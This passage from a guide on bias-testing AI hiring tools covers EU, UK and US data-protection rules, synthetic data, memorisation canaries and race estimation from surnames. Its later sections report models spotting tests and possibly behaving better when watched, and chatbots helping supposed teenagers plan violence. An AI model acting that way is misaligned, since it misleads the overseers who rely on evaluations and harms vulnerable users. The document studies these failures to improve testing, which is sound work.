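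The authorities first asked for a return to strict necessity. Inside Privacy's *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion* explains that the proposal required only that the processing be "necessary". *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the authorities were concerned about broad or abusive reliance on the exception for systems that are not high-risk. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* records that a Council draft of 23 January and a Parliament draft of 5 February both adopted the stricter standard, and the final text applies it to everyone.

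They also wanted to limit the permission to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". The final text names kinds of harm but doesn't say how serious they must be. A hiring tool easily qualifies because illegal discrimination is one of the named harms, but it is much less clear whether something like a music recommender does.

One of the authorities' other two requests was for examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify using sensitive data. The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave one example, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. The other request was for the law to confirm that the authorities would remain the main supervisors of this processing. Article 4a does not mention them, but they keep their existing powers because the amended Act leaves data protection law in force.

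### Equality monitoring in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR's two-part structure after leaving the EU, but Article 4a does not apply there. The Data Protection Act 2018 instead contains an equality-monitoring condition. It allows an organisation to use data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. The organisation also needs a basis under Article 6 and a written policy on how it protects and deletes the data.

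This condition is simpler than Article 4a. Any organisation can use it without proving that synthetic data have failed, and it does not ban sharing the data with an auditor, though the ordinary rules on necessity and security still apply. It leaves out trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data, so it would not cover face templates. A person can also require the organisation, in writing, to stop using their data for this purpose.

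The condition does not permit an organisation to use the data for decisions about particular people. If the audit finds that the tool marks down disabled applicants, the employer can correct the tool and rerun every application, but it cannot search the monitoring file for rejected disabled candidates and reopen only their cases. The condition also does not apply where the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.

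Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, an employer generally must not ask about an applicant's health before offering work, but it may ask in order to monitor the diversity of its applicants. The monitoring form should therefore be kept separate from the hiring decision. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, cites the equality condition and notes that only some characteristics protected by discrimination law are special category data. It put that guidance under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

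### United States: a rule for each sector

The United States has no equivalent of Article 9, but the CV-screening tool still faces an obstacle there because the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking applicants about disability before making a job offer. The main exception is a voluntary question that supports affirmative action. Federal contractors have had to invite applicants to answer such a question, but the Department of Labor proposed in July 2025 to end that requirement. Employers have more freedom to ask about race and sex for monitoring, and New York City's hiring-audit rule covers both but not disability.

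Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The ban is meant to keep these facts out of lending decisions, but it also leaves lenders without the labels they need for a bias audit. For most home loans, however, the law requires lenders to ask about ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor discrimination.

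A lender may also ask applicants for this information to run a "self-test". It must tell them that they need not answer, that the information is used to monitor compliance with the law, and that the lender may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. If the test meets the rule's conditions, its results are privileged, so regulators and people suing the lender generally cannot obtain them or use them against it.

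A test qualifies for the privilege only if it is designed to check the lender's compliance and creates information that the lender cannot get from its existing loan files. Surveying applicants or sending testers who pose as borrowers can qualify. A statistical analysis of existing loan files does not, even if the lender adds estimates of race. The privilege therefore favours collecting new data from people, the more intrusive method, over reanalysing old data.

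If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege. This requirement gives some legal force to the principle that nobody should collect sensitive data without committing to act on the findings. The lender can also lose the privilege by publishing the results or using them in its own defence, so the rule encourages private testing more than public accountability.

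In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove from Regulation B the principle that a lender's neutral policy can count as discrimination because of its effects. The proposal did not target the ban on asking or the self-test privilege, but it would weaken a lender's legal reason to test. Anyone planning a self-test should check which version of the rule is in force on the day the test starts.

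#### Biometric, health and children's data

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face geometry. A private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. The Act has no exception for bias testing. It does not cover a photograph alone, but it can apply to a tester whose face-recognition test computes a template from the photograph.

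People can sue under the Act without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. Amendments in 2024 let each person recover only once for repeated collection by the same method, and confirmed that people can sign their consent electronically. A negligent test on 10,000 people's faces could still cost $10 million. Illinois law also differs from the GDPR on consent at work, since an employer may make signing a release a condition of the job.

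The main US health privacy law, HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), protects information according to who holds it. It covers patient information held by health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle it for them, but not a disability that an applicant reports to the maker of a hiring tool. A hospital may use patient records without patients' permission to check the quality of its own care, which could include testing whether a diagnostic system makes more errors for Black patients. If the main aim is to produce general knowledge, the work counts as research, and the hospital normally needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

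HIPAA stops applying to a hospital's records once the hospital has de-identified them. The hospital can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that the remaining data could identify someone, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Some states protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for instance, applies to many consumer apps and websites, but it does not protect people acting as employees.

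The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to online services that are aimed at children under 13 or know that a user is under 13. These services generally need verifiable consent from a parent before they collect a child's personal information. An amended rule, with a main compliance deadline of 22 April 2026, adds biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information and forbids services to keep children's data indefinitely. Parents must also be able to accept the service while refusing to let it disclose data to third parties, unless the service needs that disclosure. When the Federal Trade Commission issued the rule, it gave disclosure for training or developing AI as an example of what a service does not need. A company that wants to send children's voice recordings to an outside AI tester should therefore plan to get separate consent.

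### When a test needs an ethics board

Alongside data protection law, research ethics rules govern what investigators do to people. In the United States, the Common Rule covers research on human subjects that about 20 federal departments and agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person whom the investigator interacts with, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. An institutional review board, the American form of ethics board, checks that the risks are reasonable and that people can give informed consent.

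Company testing often falls outside both parts of this definition. The maker of the CV-screening tool uses its own money and wants to fix one product, so the Common Rule does not require a board to review its audit. If a university ran the same survey on a federal grant to learn how hiring tools generally treat disabled people, the survey would need review or a formal exemption, even though the applicants would face much the same risk.

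One exemption, for "benign behavioural interventions", covers studies in which adults agree to do brief, harmless tasks, with limits on recording data that could identify and harm them. If the study deceives participants, they must agree beforehand that the researcher may mislead them about its nature or purpose. A study in which a chatbot recommends a poor pension plan might qualify if the pension is imaginary, but probably not if participants could act on the advice with their own savings.

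Researchers who work only with coded records may also fall outside the Common Rule. Federal guidance does not treat them as studying human subjects if nobody collected the data for their study and they cannot readily learn who the people are, for example because the holder has agreed never to release the key. The second condition is less certain to hold when an AI agent can identify people from their job histories.

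Privately funded research may still need ethics review. Maryland extends the federal standard to all research on human subjects in the state, the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for studies of medical products, and many universities and journals require approval regardless of who funds the work. In the UK, studies that recruit patients through the National Health Service usually need approval from one of its ethics committees, while universities and funders set most requirements for other studies. Rules differ between EU countries. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for providers that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before launch. In most cases, a market surveillance authority must approve the plan and participants must give informed consent.

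Approval from an ethics board does not provide the legal basis that the GDPR requires for using personal data, or the further exception it requires for sensitive data. Meeting both requirements does not make an experiment ethical, because data protection law was not designed to judge whether an experiment is fair to its participants. A company with no duty to consult a board can still ask an independent one to review its plan, which is most useful when the test deceives people or asks for facts that could harm them.

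### The main rules by type of data

| Data | EU | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR; Article 4a can permit bias audits | Article 6 basis plus the equality-monitoring condition | Employers may ask for monitoring; lenders may ask for self-tests and must ask for most home loans |
| Disability or health | As for race | As for race; employers may ask before an offer to monitor diversity | Employers may rarely ask before an offer; HIPAA binds insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors |
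| Sex | Article 6 only | Article 6 only | As for race |
| Face templates and voiceprints used to identify people | Articles 6 and 9; Article 4a can permit bias audits | Articles 6 and 9; the equality-monitoring condition does not apply | Illinois requires written notice and a release |
| Children's data online | If the service relies on consent, a parent must give it below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16 | The same rule, with the age set at 13 | A parent must generally consent for children under 13 |
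| Experiments on participants | Ethics rules vary by country and field; the AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk systems | NHS committees review many patient studies; universities and funders set most other rules | Federally funded research needs board review or an exemption; private testing often needs neither |

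## Testing with invented people and records

Article 4a of the AI Act permits a bias audit to use sensitive data only where synthetic data would not be effective, so the maker of the CV-screening tool needs to know what synthetic data can do. Synthetic data are invented records, texts or images that stand in for real ones. Applicants don't have to disclose anything, and the tester can make as many records as the test needs. The weakness of synthetic data is validity, the degree to which a test result supports the claim drawn from it. A result for invented applicants applies to real ones only if the two are alike in whatever affects the tool's decisions. Tests that use lawful substitutes for illegal images have the same weakness.

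### Four ways to invent data

The simplest method is to write cases by hand. The tool's maker might write an application from a deaf accountant who asks for a sign-language interpreter, and check that the tool does not reject her for asking. A single failure proves that the fault exists, but a hundred passes prove little about how the tool will treat the 10,000 applicants, because test writers cover only the problems they have thought of and often choose difficult cases on purpose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give these two reasons why ordinary safety tests may poorly predict how often a model will misbehave after release.

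Paired cases are two versions of one record that differ in a single detail, such as an employment gap or the applicant's name. If the tool consistently treats them differently, the cause must be that detail or something it implies. But real groups of people may differ in many details at once.

A tester can also fit a statistical model to real records and draw new ones from it. The model captures how common each value is and which values go together, such as how many accountants have a two-year employment gap, so the invented applicants have similar patterns. This can give an early estimate of how a tool treats such people, but it requires real data about the trait being tested, so it won't work for disability if nobody has asked the applicants about it.

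Finally, a language model can play a person. The tester gives it a persona, such as "a 30-year-old man", and has it answer a survey or talk to a chatbot. Testers can run thousands of long conversations this way without putting volunteers at risk. However, the test measures how one model responds to another, and people may behave differently.

### What paired CVs can measure

Economists used invented résumés long before AI hiring tools existed. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found that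 distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real job adverts, built four pairs of candidates for each, and asked every model whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. That came to 24,024 pairs per model. Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443:

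gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by up to three points, and the other four showed no clear gap. An audit of a hiring tool can therefore go out of date as soon as the vendor changes the model inside it.

These were short profiles with one-word answers, and a model that looks fair in such a test may not be fair in a real product. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and found minimal bias in simple paired tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The maker should therefore run its pairs through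 the finished tool, with the employer's own job advert and settings.

#### What a name signals

People infer class as well as race from names. For *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 names. Respondents tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes. They placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names even when they knew the person's degree, though the difference was much smaller for graduates of elite universities. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their experiment, so the effect may depend on the setting.

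The choice of names matters too. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha, which are more common names among the children of less educated Black mothers. If a hiring tool marks down Tanisha but not Nia, class may partly explain the difference. The applicant loses an interview whatever the cause, but the tool's maker needs to know the cause to fix it.

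Different signals of the same identity can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice. The prompts signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Responses to Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but responses to the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66 across different signals. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

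Disability is particularly hard to signal in an invented CV because a name does not indicate it. The CV's writer could add the sentence "I am disabled", but few real CVs contain it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit descriptions may trigger stereotypes more than indirect signals do. An employment gap or membership of a disability organisation is more realistic, but each also conveys other information about the applicant.

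#### False alarms and hidden effects

A model may score the same CV differently from one run to the next, so the tester has to know how much variation to expect by chance. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, made six versions of each profile, combining three racial groups with two genders. Even if the model ignores names, the highest and lowest of six scores will usually be further apart than two scores from repeated runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the average gap is about 2.25 times as large. In an early draft, the researchers found a value of about 2.4 for this ratio and mistook it for substantial discrimination.

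*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who planned 36 comparisons in advance across hiring, lending and medical triage. None remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Changing the task from rating applications to ranking them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' names did.

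Average scores can also hide bias in the most extreme outputs. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million CV summaries by four models. The factual content was largely the same whatever the candidate's name, but the evaluative language varied, mostly at the extremes. A maker whose tool writes summaries for recruiters should therefore examine the harshest and most glowing summaries separately.

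Producing more CVs is now easy. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* describes a pipeline in which language models write neutral CVs and then variants that change one characteristic while keeping qualifications the same. But more pairs only allow a more precise measurement of that one change's effect.

### Planted secrets

Invented data work best when the test doesn't need them to resemble data about real people. Suppose the maker trains its tool on past applications and wants to know whether the tool could reveal someone's social security number. It can add an invented applicant with a random nine-digit number to the training data, then check whether the trained model assigns that number a higher probability than other random numbers. Researchers call this planted secret a canary. A canary is better than a real number because the tester knows what it is, controls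 how often it appears in training, and exposes nobody if the model reveals it.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure of memorisation called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

To find the rank, the tester sorts all possible secrets by the probability that the model assigns to them, with the most probable at rank 1. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so the maximum exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 29.9.

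| Rank of the planted number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

If the model has learned nothing about the number, the number will typically rank about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of 1. Each additional point halves how many guesses an attacker would need.

Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they supplied the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. They also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Even a phrase they had planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for them to extract it.

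A low exposure reading is weaker evidence than a high one. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, showed in experiments at OpenAI that exposure depends on how the tester plants the secret code. The model memorised the code much more strongly when it had to produce the code but the text it was rewriting didn't contain it. When the text did contain the code, the model could learn to copy it and might not recall it later.

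The other canaries in the training data also affected the result. Codes that appeared twice had clearly higher exposure when the data also contained codes that appeared up to 64 times, but their exposure stayed at the baseline when every code appeared only twice. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend repeating the test with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with another secret in its place. The CV-screening maker should also put its canaries where real applications contain identity numbers.

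### Synthetic copies of real records

A generator fitted to real records can fail to reproduce the pattern that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose 40% of the 1,000 disabled applicants have a long employment gap, compared with 10% of the other 9,000. The tool accepts 10% of people with a gap and 33% of people without one, so it accepts about 24% of disabled applicants and 31% of the others. If the generator reproduces the number of disabled people and the number of gaps but not the link between them, 13% of each synthetic group will have a gap. The tool will then accept about 30% of both groups, and the test will not reveal the disparity.

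Generators can also copy mistakes from real records. If recruiters used to mark qualified disabled people as unqualified, the synthetic records will contain the same mistake. Auditors who treat those marks as correct may conclude that the tool makes few errors.

Rare cases are the hardest to reproduce. If only 12 of the applicants are deaf and blind, the generator may miss their unusual work histories or repeat them with small changes. Generating 1,560 such people would not give the audit the statistical power of 1,560 real ones, because all the information still comes from the original 12. Synthetic cases can still help testers explore conditions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) makes this argument for test images in fields such as autonomous driving, but says testers must check realism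 case by case.

#### When a synthetic record reveals a real person

The maker of a synthetic file cannot assume it is anonymous, because a generator can memorise its training data, as a chatbot can. A synthetic applicant who is a disabled marine biologist from Truro, born in 1988, may be a copy of the one real applicant who fits that description. Carlini and colleagues extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from Enron, a failed energy company. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tested a range of generators and found that the synthetic data either failed to prevent attacks that infer facts about real people or lost their usefulness.

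Differential privacy can reduce this risk by adding random noise, and its guarantee has a precise definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

This means one person's record can increase the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε (epsilon) is 1, that factor is about 2.7. A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection.

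The maker can protect a count, such as the number of accepted applicants in a group, by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 people at epsilon 1. This is the same for groups of any size, so the noise distorts the rates of small groups much more. The table is for groups whose size is public, and it compares the noise with the variation that chance already causes when a tool accepts 30% of people.

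| People in the group | Privacy noise in the acceptance rate | Ordinary chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,560 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |

For the largest group, the noise hardly matters. For the group of 12, it roughly equals the chance variation, which was already large enough to make the result almost useless. Publishing more counts about the same people weakens the protection, so to release four counts with a total epsilon of 1, the maker could give each an epsilon of 0.25, which would raise the noise to 5.7 people per count.

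The maker can also fit a generator with differential privacy, and the privacy guarantee then covers every record it produces. But fitting a generator means measuring many patterns and adding noise to each, which most easily hides the patterns of small groups. Carlini and colleagues found that differentially private training stopped models from memorising secrets but made them somewhat less useful. If an audit needs only acceptance rates, noisy counts from the real data are usually better than a synthetic copy of the whole file.

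### How results compare with real data

SynthPAI is a dataset for testing whether language models can infer facts such as age, income and location from someone's online comments. Earlier researchers had used real Reddit profiles but had not released them, for ethical and legal reasons. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues therefore invented 300 people, each with eight personal attributes and a writing style (*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, 2024). Language models wrote comments as these people in 103 discussion threads. The researchers then checked by hand what a reader could infer from each of the 7,823 comments.

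Forty participants tried to tell SynthPAI's invented comments from real ones and were right only 51.9% of the time. When 18 models inferred personal facts from the invented comments, their ranking matched earlier findings on real profiles, although their accuracy was about 10% lower on average. One reason is that real people sometimes state their age or income outright, which the researchers had told their invented users not to do. SynthPAI can therefore help show which model is better at inferring personal facts, but not what share of real Reddit users a model could profile.

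Invented comments that look real individually can still be unrealistic as a collection. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that SynthPAI's invented users have shorter posting histories than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts. Such differences can affect every study that uses the dataset. *Beyond PII* (2025), which studied how well people can estimate what a model might infer about them, took its texts from SynthPAI because it was the only public dataset of its kind.

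Role-played users have shown larger differences from real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real participants on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a user. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people.

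The errors can make a system look worse as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents completed none of the hardest tasks with simulated users but 30.8% of them with real participants in the United States. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, their success rate was 60% with simulated users and 39% with real ones, so a tester cannot correct the errors by subtracting the same amount from every score.

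Stereotyped personas are a particular problem for bias audits. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models' simulated survey answers with those of real people. Demographic identity predicted opinions much more strongly in the simulated answers than in the real ones, and the models produced group differences that did not exist among real people. If a language model writes CVs for "disabled applicants", the audit may therefore measure that model's stereotypes as well as bias in the tool being tested.

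A persona can also change during the test. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that two simulated users with the same description could effectively become different people under different test conditions. In a test of pension advice, for example, the model simulating the user might play a man with little financial knowledge when the chatbot is pushy and a more experienced investor when it is neutral. The tester would then be comparing different people as well as different chatbots. Specifying more about the persona beforehand, including his financial knowledge, reduces the problem.

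### Simulated teenagers

Invented people are especially useful in child-safety tests because nobody should ask a distressed 13-year-old to test whether a chatbot will help plan an attack. In March 2026, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the researchers created accounts for two invented 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses. Eight of the ten chatbots helped the supposed teenagers plan violence. The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues* describes an earlier CCDH study of ChatGPT, in which researchers flagged more than half of 1,200 responses as potentially harmful.

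Adults wrote these conversations, and children may use different words, change the subject or stop earlier. The tests also measure only how often the chatbot helps with such requests, while the frequency of harm depends on how often teenagers make them as well. If one in 10,000 teenage conversations included such a request and the chatbot helped half the time, harmful help would occur in one conversation in 20,000.

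Even the second figure depends on the script. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* reports that the CCDH and CNN researchers gradually steered the conversations from distress towards planning. This gradual approach is more realistic than a single blunt request, but the researchers still chose where each conversation went. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* links harmful answers to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to match a person's beliefs, so a more insistent script may produce worse answers.

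The length of the conversation also affects the results. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* reports that in another test with teenage accounts, chatbots did fairly well in brief exchanges about mental health but much worse in long ones. These objections weaken any claim about how many teenagers receive harmful advice, but not the finding that a chatbot gave such advice to an account whose registered user was 13.

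### When a model can recognise the test

Models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the results will make it seem safer than it is.

When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Models mention tests less often when nobody asks. In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, 1.2% to 26.8% of samples contained explicit reasoning about being tested, compared with 0.018% for real conversations.

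Researchers had seen this ability in earlier models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of tests like these. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. Telling a model that it is dealing with real users has limited effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being tested between 15% and 55%.

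A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six freely downloadable models to separate test questions from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the separation scored above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Some of the internal difference may reflect writing style, but style is also a cue that a model can use. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was under test.

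It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it was being tested and in 39% of the others. Awareness may not explain the difference, because the episodes that look most like tests may also contain the most obvious dangers. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, but it guessed that the test called for pouring a liquid and poured it. The researchers saw no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes.

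Models can spot a test more easily when its data are artificial, because such data tend to contain repeated phrases, tidy formats and implausible details. CVs that are identical except for names from a famous discrimination experiment may resemble academic papers in a model's training data. A hiring tool could then treat the invented applicants more evenly than real ones. This might partly explain why Karvonen and Marks found more bias after adding realistic details, but the details could also have caused the bias directly. Fictional workplaces in deception tests can contain similar signs that they are invented.

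*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to make tests more realistic, including using real system prompts and software tools and replaying real usage. Replaying real usage brings back the privacy problem. There are also limits to how realistic a test can be. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some dangerous tasks may look like tests because nobody yet gives them to AI systems in real life.

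### Checks before relying on synthetic data

Before the maker relies on invented applicants, it should run the following checks:

- Plant a known bias. The maker can set a copy of the tool to take points off every CV with a certain name, then see whether the audit detects it. Morla and colleagues used a planted bias to confirm that their benchmark could detect a large disparity. If an audit misses the planted bias, its failure to find a real one means little.
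- Run identical CVs more than once. This shows how much the tool's scores vary by chance. A comparison of six groups needs a chance estimate for six groups.
- Signal the characteristic in several ways. If an employment gap and a stated disability point to opposite biases, the maker should report both results and not average them.
- Compare the whole collection with a sample of real applications. The maker can look at the length of CVs, the number of employment gaps and the spread of the tool's scores. For chatbots, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a similar check, which compares real and simulated conversations about the same tasks on eight dimensions.
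- Ask another model to pick the invented application from a pair containing one real and one invented. If it succeeds much more than half the time, its explanations may show what to fix.
- Look for copies of real people. If the maker fitted a generator to real records, it should plant canaries in the training data and search the output for them, as well as for close matches to real applicants.

The sample of real applications can be fairly small, and it does not need to record who is disabled if the maker only wants to check whether the invented CVs look realistic. The sample is still personal data, so the maker needs a legal basis for using it.

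## Estimating race or sex from names and addresses

Invented applicants cannot show how the CV-screening tool treated the 10,000 people who actually applied. The maker has those people's names and addresses, and can use them to estimate race or sex without asking anyone. US lenders and regulators often do this because the law limits what lenders may ask. The estimates can support an audit, but the size of the measured gap depends heavily on how the auditor uses them.

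### How surname geocoding works

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census figures on the race of people with each common surname, then adjusts them for the area where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ total

P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. The total is the sum of the products for each race, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

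Suppose an applicant's surname gives a 60% chance that she is Black and a 40% chance that she is white. Her neighbourhood holds 0.02% of the country's Black people and 0.01% of its white people.

- Black: 0.60 × 0.0002 = 0.00012
- White: 0.40 × 0.0001 = 0.00004
- Probability that she is Black: 0.00012 ÷ 0.00016 = 75%

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not strictly true. For example, Hispanic people whose surnames are common in Cuba are more likely than other Hispanic people to live in Miami. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) mentions a correction that uses voter files, which list names and addresses together.

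The probabilities also need to be calibrated. For example, of the applicants given a 75% probability of being Black, 75% should be Black. Census figures describe residents, and applicants may differ from them. If Black residents are half as likely to apply for a job as white residents with the same surname and address, only 60% of the applicants given a 75% probability will be Black.

Estimating sex is simpler than estimating race. If nine in ten people with a certain first name are women, an applicant with that name is given a 90% chance of being a woman. The applicant's address adds almost nothing, since most areas have similar numbers of men and women. The auditor needs figures for the right country, because Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. The method cannot identify non-binary applicants.

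### Three estimates from the same decisions

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants live in a neighbourhood where each has an 80% probability of being Black, and another 1,000 live where the probability is 20%. Everyone else is white, and the probabilities are accurate. The lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants wherever they live. It therefore approves 540 people in the first neighbourhood and 660 in the second. An auditor who knows only the probabilities and the decisions could estimate the racial gap in three ways:

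- Classify everyone by the likelier group. The first neighbourhood counts as Black and the second as white, so the gap is 66% − 54% = 12 points.
- Weight each person by probability. Someone with an 80% probability counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The approval rate for Black applicants comes to (0.8 × 540 + 0.2 × 660) ÷ 1,000 = 56.4%, and the rate for white applicants to 63.6%, a gap of 7.2 points.
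- Use regression to find how quickly approval falls as the probability of being Black rises. It falls by 12 points between 20% and 80%, so between 0% and 100% it would fall by 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points.

Only regression gives the true gap of 20 points. Suppose instead that the lender ignores race and approves 50% of applicants in the first neighbourhood and 70% in the second. Most Black applicants live in the first, so their approval rate is 54%, compared with 66% for white applicants.

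| | Approval depends only on race | Approval depends only on neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 points | 12 points |
| Classification | 12 points | 20 points |
| Weighting | 7.2 points | 12 points |
| Regression | 20 points | 33 points |

Approval rates of 54% and 66% in the two neighbourhoods are consistent with a true gap of 20 points if only race matters, or 7.2 points if only the neighbourhood does. In the second case, weighting gives the correct gap and regression gives almost three times that. More data would not help the auditor choose between the two methods.

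### When two estimates bracket the truth

In both examples, the true gap is no smaller than the weighted estimate and no larger than the regression estimate. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, proved when this happens. Let Y be 1 for a rejected applicant, B be 1 for a Black applicant, and b be the estimated probability that the applicant is Black. In a large sample with calibrated probabilities:

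weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

The covariance in the weighting formula is positive if Black applicants are rejected more often than white applicants with the same estimated probability of being Black. The covariance in the regression formula is positive if, among applicants of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are rejected more often. When both are positive, weighting gives a lower limit on the racial disparity and regression gives an upper limit. When both are negative, weighting gives the upper limit and regression the lower.

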